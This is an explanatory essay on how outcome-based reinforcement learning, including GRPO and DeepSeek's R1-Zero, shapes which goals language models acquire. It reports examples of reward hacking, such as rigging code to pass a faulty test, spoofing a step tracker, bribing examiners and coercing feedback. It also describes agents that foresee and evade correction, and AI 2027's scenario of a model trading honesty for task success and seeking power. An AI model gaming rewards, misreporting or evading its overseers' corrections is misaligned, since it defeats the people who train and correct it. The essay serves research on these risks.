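# Reinforcement learning on outcomes and the range of goals AI training can produce

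## Goals, intelligence and the stages of training a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. People wrote most of that text, so a model that imitates it learns human ways of acting as well as vocabulary. If it continues a story about a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper will try to sell things. In this sense the model inherits human aims. Since 2024 developers have also used more and more outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the result of an attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score does not depend on whether a person would have done the task in that way or for that reason. What goals does a model develop when developers reward it only for results?

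Suppose there are three coding assistants. One aims to produce working software, one aims to pass tests, and one aims to win the approval of whatever is grading it. A developer asks each of them for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number and tests it on a few inputs. All three assistants write the same correct function, because correct code serves all three goals. But suppose the developer mistakenly writes a test that expects 54 for the input 10, when the correct answer is 55. The assistant that aims to produce working software submits correct code, which fails the test, and points out the mistake. The assistant that aims to pass tests submits a function that returns 54 for that input. The approval-seeking assistant does the same if the test program alone grades the work, but it reports the mistake if a person will read the work and would dislike a rigged answer.

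Here, saying that a system "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it has a goal, an outcome it pursues across varied circumstances, changing its methods when they fail. Armstrong's 2013 philosophy paper *General Purpose Intelligence* used a similar informal test, in which an agent that ends up making ice cream from very different starting positions has ice cream among its goals. A strategy is a way of pursuing a goal, and it can be new while the goal stays the same. An assistant that finds an algorithm no programmer has written down may still want only working software, so a strange method is poor evidence of a strange goal. A reachable goal is one that some feasible training process would produce, rather than one that is merely possible in principle.

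### Possible goals and reachable goals

Discussions of what an AI might want usually start from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent could use that skill to cure a disease or, in his example, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

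This narrow definition helps Bostrom answer an old objection, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is morally right and act on it. He allowed that there may be moral facts which move any fully rational agent, but replied that a system could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. His caveats are minor. A very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

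The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. In a footnote, Bostrom denied that it makes it practically easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguments for the thesis establish the very weak claim that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motive. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, makes the stronger claim that an agent that pursues paperclips is possible and need not be twisted or inefficient. Even this claim doesn't establish which agents a particular training procedure will find.

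Practical orthogonality is the claim that people could actually build highly capable AI with almost any goal. Armstrong treated the two claims separately. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he set aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!") and goals too complex for the agent to store or consult. He then asked what "can exist" means. He illustrated existence in theory with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer can run AIXI, but one can imagine it designing a machine that could run in the real world and serve the same goal. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible has to hold, among other things, that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a capable system to follow that goal.

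Armstrong's argument about systems that people could build started from human motives. He thought that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could build one with any goal a person has ever had. Designers could then go beyond human motives, for instance by rewarding a saintly system for ever more saintly behaviour. He also described a system modelled on employment. People will do an extraordinary range of things for pay, so a single program that combined employer and employee, with pay as an internal reward channel, would work towards anything the employer part could measure. If the employee part were at all like a human being, he expected it to soon adopt the assigned aims as its own. The arrangement closely resembles outcome-based reinforcement learning, with the grader as employer, though Armstrong offered it as a thought experiment and had no trained system to test it on.

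These arguments show what a determined designer might manage. Armstrong settled for the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals very little, and did not claim to have proved the thesis for systems people could build. He also observed that real teams use particular methods, which will probably target a narrow part of the space of goals. A goal that a designer could produce may therefore never appear, because nobody trains for it and no ordinary training run happens to produce it.

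He described two ways practical orthogonality could fail. Whole categories of goals might be impossible for any superintelligence that people could design, which he called incompleteness, or all such systems might end up with one of a small set of goals, which he called convergence. He judged convergence very unlikely, partly because designers who saw it coming would work against it, but he found incompleteness harder to dismiss. He then asked those who expect AI systems to miss their designers' intended goals why the resulting goals should be similar rather than varied. That is still the right question to ask about training on rewards. A model that fails to acquire the intended goal might acquire almost any other, or repeated training runs might all produce something like the goal of satisfying the grader.

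*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning in organisms evolved to serve survival, so what a creature learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence comes with values built in. It concludes that scenarios of a superintelligence turning the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic. The argument is weak against the claim that intelligence and values can be separated in principle, since how evolution made minds does not limit how else minds could come about. It is stronger against practical orthogonality, because training, like evolution, shapes abilities and aims together. But it is not particularly reassuring about reward training. If a learner's values follow from what its learning was for, a model that learned to reason by earning scores might be expected to value whatever earned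 them.

Bostrom suggested that one way to predict what an AI will want is to look at the human template from which it may have inherited its goals. He had in mind copying an individual brain into software, and he warned that the copy's goals could become corrupted during the copying or later enhancement. A language model is based much more loosely on humans, since it learns from a large body of writing instead of copying one brain, and its later stages of training correspond to the enhancement Bostrom described.

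### Where each stage gets its information about good behaviour

The stages below follow Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book*, a textbook by a researcher who has trained many openly released models. The first stage is **text prediction**, which produces a base model. The model learns only from what people have written, without being told what good behaviour is. The training text includes both sound advice and broken code, and the model learns from them in whatever proportions they appear. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives the name and then continues with dated news items that look like parts of a web page. Similarly, a base model that completes a program will write the sort of program people write, including the bugs.

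The next stage is **imitation of chosen examples**, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers continue the same prediction training on questions paired with good answers, until the model reliably answers a question and stops. Whoever writes or selects the examples decides what counts as good. People used to do this, but Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. At this stage, a coding assistant writes like the programmers in its examples, and its code has never been scored.

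**Reward from human preferences** is the first score used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number r. It estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For each pair in which people chose A, training reduces −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), which raises r(A) relative to r(B). The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from a reference model (the KL penalty).

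The information about good behaviour now comes from annotators, indirectly through the reward model. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Their biases, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that agree with the reader, can pass through the reward model into the language model. Because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, its score can keep rising after the real quality of the answers has started to fall. A coding assistant trained this way is rewarded for code that looks right to a reader.

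With **reward from automatic checks**, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checking program replaces the reward model. For an arithmetic problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. For code, it runs tests and typically gives 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise, though some developers grant partial credit. The model makes several attempts at each task, and an algorithm such as GRPO raises the probability of the attempts that earned reward. According to Lambert, this cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems. The model's information about good behaviour comes from whoever wrote the test or the answer key. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it gets at most one bit per attempt, which doesn't include anything about what the code is for.

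As long as the tests are right, all three coding assistants earn a reward of 1, so the one that wants working software gets no advantage. Where the tests are wrong, that assistant earns less than the other two. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimization in domains with automatic checks, and gives this as a reason most developers leave out a learned reward model there. How robust they are must depend on how often the checks are wrong and whether the model can find those errors.

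Many tasks, such as creative writing, have no such check. For these, developers can use **reward from model judges**, in which a language model grades the answers. One technique uses a rubric. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* explains that developers break the behaviour they want into written criteria, often specific to the prompt, and the judge scores the answer on each criterion before combining the scores. Another technique is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and which relies on a written set of principles. A summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, describes how these principles guide a model's critiques of answers and the preference pairs used in later training. With model judges, the approval-seeking assistant again has a reader to please, this time a model. The information in the reward comes partly from the people who wrote the criteria and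 partly from the judge, whose grades reflect what it learned from human text as well as its own faults, such as a bias towards its own output.

Developers do not always follow this order, and those who train reasoning models freely mix and rearrange the stages. Another distinction, which applies across the stages, is between outcome rewards, which score only how an attempt ends, and process rewards, which score the steps along the way. Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise the expected sum of rewards over an episode (one complete attempt), and with an outcome reward every term except the last is zero. A model can therefore reason badly, reach the right answer and receive the full reward. A typical process reward model learns to label each step of the reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect. It could in principle give a lower score to the assistant that tailors its function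 to a faulty test, if the tailoring shows in the steps.

In self-play, a system trains with or against copies of itself, so nobody has to supply examples of good play. Synthetic data is training data written by models rather than people, and it can be used at any stage of training, as questions, answers or judgements.

### Attributing a goal to a model

The claim that a model wants tests to pass is an inference from what the model does in varied situations and from measurements of activity inside the network. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is explicit about this in its "behavioral selection model", an account of how training favours some motives over others. It defines a motivation as a pattern that favours the actions it predicts will lead to some result. Attributing a motivation to an AI helps to predict its decisions, but does not imply that any part of the network is structured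 like a belief or a motive. A motivation in this sense can fall well short of a goal as defined above. One of Redwood's examples is that code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket.

An AI's motives are worth studying because its behaviour in training is not enough to determine them. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motives behind it. The post also acknowledges that the behavioural selection model leaves out something important, which is how an AI's own reflection affects its motives.

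To learn which of the three coding assistants a training run has produced, a researcher has to test the model in cases where the three goals call for different actions. The wrong Fibonacci test separates the assistant whose goal is working software from the other two. A second case, with the same wrong test and a grader who reads the code, separates the assistant whose goal is passing tests from the one whose goal is approval. A single result in either case is weak evidence, since a model may return 54 because it is confused or because the instructions seemed to require it. The evidence is stronger if the model keeps producing the same outcome when the researcher changes the task, the wording and the grader, and if it finds another way to that outcome when the first stops working.

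## The argument that training on outcomes widens the range of AI goals

A language model gets its first motives from human writing, and the argument that outcome-based reinforcement learning widens the range of AI goals starts there. It has four premises:

1. Human data keeps a model's goals near human ones.
2. Training on outcomes weakens this anchor to human data.
3. With a weaker anchor, more goals become reachable.
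4. The model stays capable as the anchor weakens.

If all four are true, ordinary training could produce capable AI with goals that no imitator of human text would have. If only the fourth is false, strange goals will appear in systems too weak to make much progress toward them.

The first premise is more plausible if changing the text a model reads changes what it later pursues. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) cites an experiment that tested this for reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Whether a model reward hacked seemed to depend partly on whether it had read documents claiming that AI models tend to do so. But the experiment also suggests that learning from human text may not keep a model's goals close to human ones, because science fiction is full of machines with inhuman goals and a model could imitate one of those. Clearer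 evidence against the premise would be a model that had only ever imitated people and still pursued something no writer had described.

The best evidence for the second premise would be motives that grow less human as a developer adds outcome training to the same base model. Finding every motive of the trained model in the base model's output, only less often, would count against the premise. Where developers use a KL penalty, it might also keep the trained model's motives close to the base model's.

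The third premise needs separate evidence, because a model that loses one constraint is still constrained by the reward. To support the premise, training runs with different tasks and graders would have to end in clearly different goals, and the premise fails if they all end in the same one. A system that learned with little human data and was still good at a broad range of real work would support the fourth premise. A model that lost its general abilities as it moved away from human text would count against it.

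### A wider, a moved and a narrower range

Suppose a hundred teams start from the same base model, each trains a coding assistant with its own tasks and grader, and somebody can tell what each assistant's goal is. Before the outcome training, the goals cluster around those of a conscientious programmer. If some assistants afterwards aim for working software while others aim for very short code, many tests, or something nobody has a name for, the range has grown. If all hundred aim for code that runs fast, whether or not it does what the user needs, the range has moved but is no larger. If ninety-five of them aim for a high score from the grader, the range has shrunk.

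The first two premises are true in all three cases, but the third is true only where the range of goals has grown. A single assistant with an odd goal is consistent with any of the three cases, so evidence about the range has to come from many training runs.

It also matters whether anybody intended the goal. Developers can aim for a goal by choosing what to reward, but training can also produce goals that nobody chose. The range of intended goals and the range of unintended goals could change in opposite directions. Developers who can reward anything they can measure can aim for more goals than developers who depend on human examples. But if every reward produces an agent that games it, developers will get much the same agent whatever they aim for.

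### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation limits what AI can do. They write that high-quality human data is running out, and that no amount of it contains theorems nobody has proved. Human judgement is another limit, because if an expert scores experiments from the proposals alone, the agent can't discover that one the expert underrates would have worked. Silver and Sutton would rather reward agents for measured consequences such as exam results, heart rate, profit or carbon dioxide levels. A person's report can also count as a consequence if it is based on the result, such as eating a cake rather than reading its recipe.

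Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as an example of what training on outcomes makes possible. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks them. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to find non-human ways of reasoning. They point out that an agent that had learned to think from people a thousand years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

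Most of this argument concerns knowledge and strategies, but its account of reward also bears on goals. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that turns a user's request into a reward combining measured signals. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and it would adjust the mixture if the user became dissatisfied. They conclude that people could direct agents towards any combination of such signals. This claim is about the goals people could try to give agents.

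Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents of this kind could become extremely capable, but he expects them to be callously indifferent to people. Suppose an agent watches Ahmed join a queue and get ice cream. It learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but that gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants some. Most people also want to do what others do because, on Byrnes's account, the human brain's reward function includes social instincts. A language model gets its human tendencies from text prediction, which turns each observed word directly into a tendency to write that word, so the model copies human kindness along with everything else. An agent that learned only from rewards like those Silver and Sutton suggest would have neither source of kindness.

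Byrnes then looks for ways to game the proposed rewards. An agent scored on the user's step count could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one scored on a Spanish exam five years later could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback doesn't help if the agent can force the user to give better feedback. He imagines a system that chooses among rewards built from a hundred measurements, and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit" because every choice is bad.

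Byrnes and his opponents therefore agree that developers could use a wide range of rewards, but disagree about what agents would result. The agents he describes might pursue step counts or exam results, but none would care about people. In that respect, their goals are less like human goals and more like each other. He doesn't think this is inevitable. He writes that some combination of reward and training environment would probably make a capable agent compassionate, but that nobody has found it.

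He also describes a process that makes goals harder to predict. Many reinforcement learning agents choose plans using a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. On unfamiliar plans, the estimate can differ from the actual reward. His example is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug even though it would be rewarding. This is a form of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere.

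Silver and Sutton's best answer is that people can correct a reward, just as they change a target when they notice someone gaming it. For example, the reward of an agent that makes paperclips could change at the first signs of human concern, long before the agent had used up the Earth. They admit that this guarantees nothing. Byrnes accepts that repeated correction works today and expects it to keep working for a while, but he thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prepare for it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that gaming will return as a serious problem because programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language.

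Whether such agents will be capable enough for this to matter depends on the fourth premise. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing agents never made the transition from simulators with clear rewards to open-ended reality. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting that transition without pretraining or human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors.

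### Motives that training wears away

Current language models start from human text, so the question is how further training affects the motives they already have. AI 2027 (2025), a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a stage-by-stage guess. In this account, text prediction gives the model a flexible ability to simulate any author, and alignment training then makes it consistently simulate one, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

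"Agency training", which teaches the model to carry out tasks, gradually distorts this identity. The model may adopt a looser definition of honesty, under which a convenient turn of phrase is not a lie, or it may start to sacrifice honesty when a lie would complete the task. Means can also become ends. At first the model gathers information and resources because they help it assist people. Working through that justification takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the model goes on gathering resources for their own sake.

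A later model in the scenario, Agent-4, ends up with drives to write working code, find problems quickly and budget its computing resources, along with less explicit drives to gain knowledge and power. An ambitious engineer might have all of these drives, but Agent-4, unlike the engineer, has almost no concern for human preferences. In this scenario the range of goals moves, though the authors are not confident about where it would move to. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalled that they gave the goal they depicted a probability of maybe 10% or 20%.

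In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Lifland each estimated how likely various kinds of goal were to be prominent in Agent-3, the model before Agent-4. More than one kind can be prominent at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals in the developer's written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
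| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, or generally useful things such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The three forecasters share many assumptions, but their estimates of how likely the model is to seek reward differ by a factor of ten. This matters for the range of goals because reward-seeking is the main candidate for a goal that many different training runs would share. The argument for it is that a model with any other goal will sometimes lose points by pursuing that goal, and each loss can lead training to shift the model towards reward. Kokotajlo also lists the replies that another goal might never conflict with reward during training, or might conflict so rarely that training ends before the model shifts. Another reply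 he lists is that most people also learn by reinforcement but aren't obsessed with being reinforced.

### Counting possible goals

One consideration Kokotajlo lists in favour of "something else" is that the vast majority of possible goals belong in that row. According to this counting argument, many goals would lead a model to do well in training, if only because doing well helps it achieve them later. Developers want very few of those goals, so they will probably get one they don't want.

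Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were disputing the claim that trained models will probably scheme against their developers, but the objection applies to goals in general. Neural networks often learn simple rules from small samples, even though a similar count would imply that they can't learn anything. Suppose a network is learning a rule that sorts strings of 20 binary digits into two classes, and it sees the correct class for 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible strings. Then 2^1,047,576 different rules fit everything it has seen, and almost all of them do no better than chance on the remaining strings. Counting the possible results is a poor way to predict which one will occur, because training strongly favours some rules over others.

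Proponents can concede this and ask which goals training favours. Kokotajlo describes a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. So training does not always favour the intended goal, even one as simple as getting the cheese. But this is weak evidence that training on outcomes widens the range of goals, because the network learned an obvious proxy that somebody who had seen the mazes might have guessed. Many odder goals also fitted its training, such as avoiding cheese everywhere except the top right, and it learned none of those.

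### Behaviour that was already there

Other doubters reject the second premise and hold that later training mostly draws out behaviour the base model already had. Some forum writers argue that a model can pursue aims only because it learned to predict people who pursue aims, so reinforcement learning will build on that human core instead of creating a new agent. The persona selection model is a more developed account of this kind. Byrnes accepts much of this for the models of 2025. In the comments under his reply, he says they get the vast majority of their tendencies from pretraining, and a bit of reinforcement learning then raises some of those tendencies above others.

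He answers that the proportions are changing. He already saw small but increasing amounts of callous behaviour in models that developers had trained to reason using rewards, and he expects more as a larger share of ability comes from rewards. He contrasts these models with the Bing chatbot of 2023, which he believes learned by imitation alone and which behaved very badly, but in a recognisably human way. Critics of the elicitation view also point out that the exact wording of a request matters much less than it used to, and take this as a sign that models have moved away from text prediction. Defenders of the view reply that making sense of a loosely worded request is a very human skill.

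In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn explains some strange behaviour without assuming that models have strange goals. The essay draws on work at Anthropic, which found that a pattern of activity resembling desperation appears inside a model that keeps failing at a task, and that this pattern is linked to reward hacking. Developers also gain the most from training a model on tasks it usually fails, such as those it fails on one try but passes at least once in 64. 1a3orn infers that models probably spend much of their training in something like desperation. If so, a model that rigs a test is doing what a desperate student might do, and its behaviour is still anchored to human data. Proponents of the argument that outcome training widens the range of goals can answer that the reward makes rigging more likely whatever first caused it, and that after enough rewards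 the model may cheat without any sign of desperation.

Some forum writers conclude that developers should use less reinforcement learning, or easier tasks that a model passes about once in four tries. They would give up the last few per cent of performance to leave room for motives other than finishing the task. Another suggestion is to keep the largest model almost free of reinforcement learning, use it for conversation and research planning, and leave programming to smaller specialist models. One commenter objected that the drive to finish tasks is what makes the models useful. When he asked about an obscure rule in a video game, a model found 84 megabytes of the game's decompiled source code and worked out the answer.

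Another commenter illustrated the trade-off with made-up numbers. If each hard task teaches ten times as much as an easy one but does a hundred times as much damage to the model's motives, a developer who used ten times as many easy tasks instead would get the same ability with a tenth of the damage. If each hard task does only ten times the damage, switching to easy tasks gains nothing. The commenter knew of no measurement that would show which case is closer to the truth.

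### Where the predictions differ

Researchers could give copies of one base model different amounts of outcome training. Byrnes's argument and AI 2027 both imply that human-like motives should fade as the amount increases. If outcome training only draws out motives the base model already has, the motives of the most heavily trained copy should also appear, perhaps rarely, when researchers sample the base model many times. Researchers could also remove documents about reward hacking from the pretraining text. If pretraining continues to shape a model's goals, this should still make a difference after heavy outcome training. Kokotajlo calls it an open question whether reinforcement learning removes such effects.

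1a3orn's account implies that models will cheat less on easier tasks even if the graders have the same flaws. Someone who thinks reward is the main cause of cheating would expect it to continue wherever it increases reward.

Repeated training runs with different graders would show how training on outcomes affects the range of goals. The goals might vary unpredictably, each grader might produce its own predictable proxy, or nearly every model might seek a high score. To identify models that seek a high score, Kokotajlo suggests setting traps in which a model actually receives a large reward for plainly breaking its written rules. A model that wants reward should break them unless it suspects a trap.

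Silver and Sutton expect people to be able to keep correcting agents that learn from experience, while Byrnes expects those agents to cooperate only as long as it serves them. Successfully correcting a weak agent is consistent with both views. Their views differ on an agent that can anticipate the correction and plan around it.

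## How reasoning models are trained on outcomes

Byrnes expects models' motives to become less human as more of their ability comes from rewards. The shift he has in mind began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. That autumn, according to Lambert's RLHF Book, he and the other developers of Tülu 3, an open model, gave the method its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 at mathematics and which anyone could download. DeepSeek described the training in detail in a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. OpenAI had given no comparable account of o1, so much of what outsiders know about this kind of training at scale comes from R1.

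### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer with other answers that the same model gave to the same question. For one mathematics problem, a step goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers. DeepSeek used sixteen per question, but eight are enough for an example.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two of the eight match.
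3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.25. That leaves 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.
4. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer now has an "advantage" of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.
5. It changes the network's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

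If a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). This is 1 when half the group succeeds and about 3.87 when one answer in sixteen does, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a routine one. If every answer succeeds or every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Researchers disagree about whether such training can add new abilities or only makes rare successes common.

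The advantage does not depend on why an answer matched. If the eight answers are graded with the faulty Fibonacci test, and two are rigged to pass it while the other six are correct, the rigged answers each get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct ones each get −0.58.

Two terms in the formula limit how far the model moves. One is a clip, which removes the incentive to raise or lower an answer's probability beyond a set ratio in a single update. The other is the KL penalty. When training R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeek-R1*) gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. After the first 400 steps, the penalty therefore no longer measured the distance from the base model. They did this because they expected a model to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps and wanted to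 leave it room to explore.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) started from a version of GRPO with no KL penalty, and noted that other reports of large training runs also leave it out. The KL penalty is therefore a poor reason to expect a reasoning model to keep its base model's motives.

### R1-Zero

Before R1, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding its base model without supervised fine-tuning first. Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for using the tags. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning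 tasks because they had seen models exploit them during long training.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. With a majority vote over several attempts, it reached 86.7%. Its reasoning also grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common after about step 8,000. The researchers call the sudden use of "wait" an "aha moment", but they also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200. Both length and accuracy jumped at that step, so the new limit may explain part of the change.

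R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning. Its base model had read mostly those two languages, and a program that compares final answers gives the same reward whatever language the reasoning is in. This is direct evidence that outcome training can weaken a human convention that the reward doesn't enforce. The departure is small, though, since bilingual people also switch between languages, and some later models have used much odder vocabulary.

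R1-Zero is the clearest public example of a language model that learned to reason from outcomes without human demonstrations, though only its reinforcement learning stage did without them. The base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues think the mathematics and code in this text let it produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The results cover only accuracy and style of reasoning, so they show at most that the model learned new strategies, not which goals it had. A model with the goal of pleasing a grader could have produced the same results as one with the goal of solving the problem.

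### What DeepSeek put back

R1-Zero was hard to read and weak outside reasoning tasks. To make R1, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. The first imitation stage used a few thousand examples adapted from R1-Zero's reasoning. They kept R1-Zero's correct and readable attempts, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

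R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, whereas R1 often writes "I". The researchers say the motive for this change was mainly commercial, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. They warn that the style reflects choices made at DeepSeek and could lead users to trust the model more than they should. Human-sounding reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model's motives have stayed human, because developers can add that style afterwards.

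The first round of reinforcement learning for R1 included a language reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek then collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from the resulting model, keeping only correct ones that didn't mix languages. It added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions and other subjects, and trained a model to imitate all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

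| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
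| R1 | Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

The drop of almost 19 points on AIME from R1-Zero to Dev1 is a poor measure of how human-readable data affects performance, because Dev1 had been trained on only a few thousand examples, while R1-Zero had gone through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The finished R1 is a fairer comparison. It scores slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad, and it follows instructions far better. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human-readable data, because the two models differ in many other ways.

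Guo and colleagues tested the language reward separately, but only on a small model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more in its reasoning. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. Restoring this one human convention therefore reduced performance only a little, but nobody has made a comparable measurement for restoring a motive.

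It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning changed R1 directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the 800,000-sample stage as continuing from the model that reinforcement learning had just produced, but the DeepSeek paper's appendix describes it as restarting from the base model. If the appendix is right, R1 learned most of its reasoning by imitating a model trained with reinforcement learning, and only the last 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning were applied to R1 itself.

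### How large outcome training has become

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, R1 took 41,000, and making data for the imitation stages took 5,000. Lambert compares the total with the 2.8 million GPU-hours used to pretrain the base model, which gives about 5%. Comparing GPU-hours somewhat exaggerates the amount of computation relative to pretraining. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pretraining, because the model spends so much of reinforcement learning writing answers. At the midpoints of those ranges, R1-Zero, R1 and the data together would have taken 2–3% as much arithmetic as pretraining.

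Figures for how much computing the largest developers use for reinforcement learning are mostly guesses. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* tried to reconstruct them from launch charts, including one for o1 from which OpenAI had removed the computing figures. In early 2026, Cursor claimed in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had used more computing after pretraining its coding model than during it. The company said it had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model.

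| Model | Computing for later training, relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (September 2024) | About 1% | Ord's rough estimate |
| R1 (January 2025) | About 5% | GPU-hours published by DeepSeek |
| o3 (2025) | Perhaps 10% | Ord's illustration, from a tenfold increase over o1 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About equal | Ord's reading of a chart from its developer, xAI |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | More than 100% | Cursor's statement, without figures |

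Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equality but were probably close. The Cursor figure covers all training after pretraining and concerns a specialised model, so it is not a reliable guide to what those three companies do.

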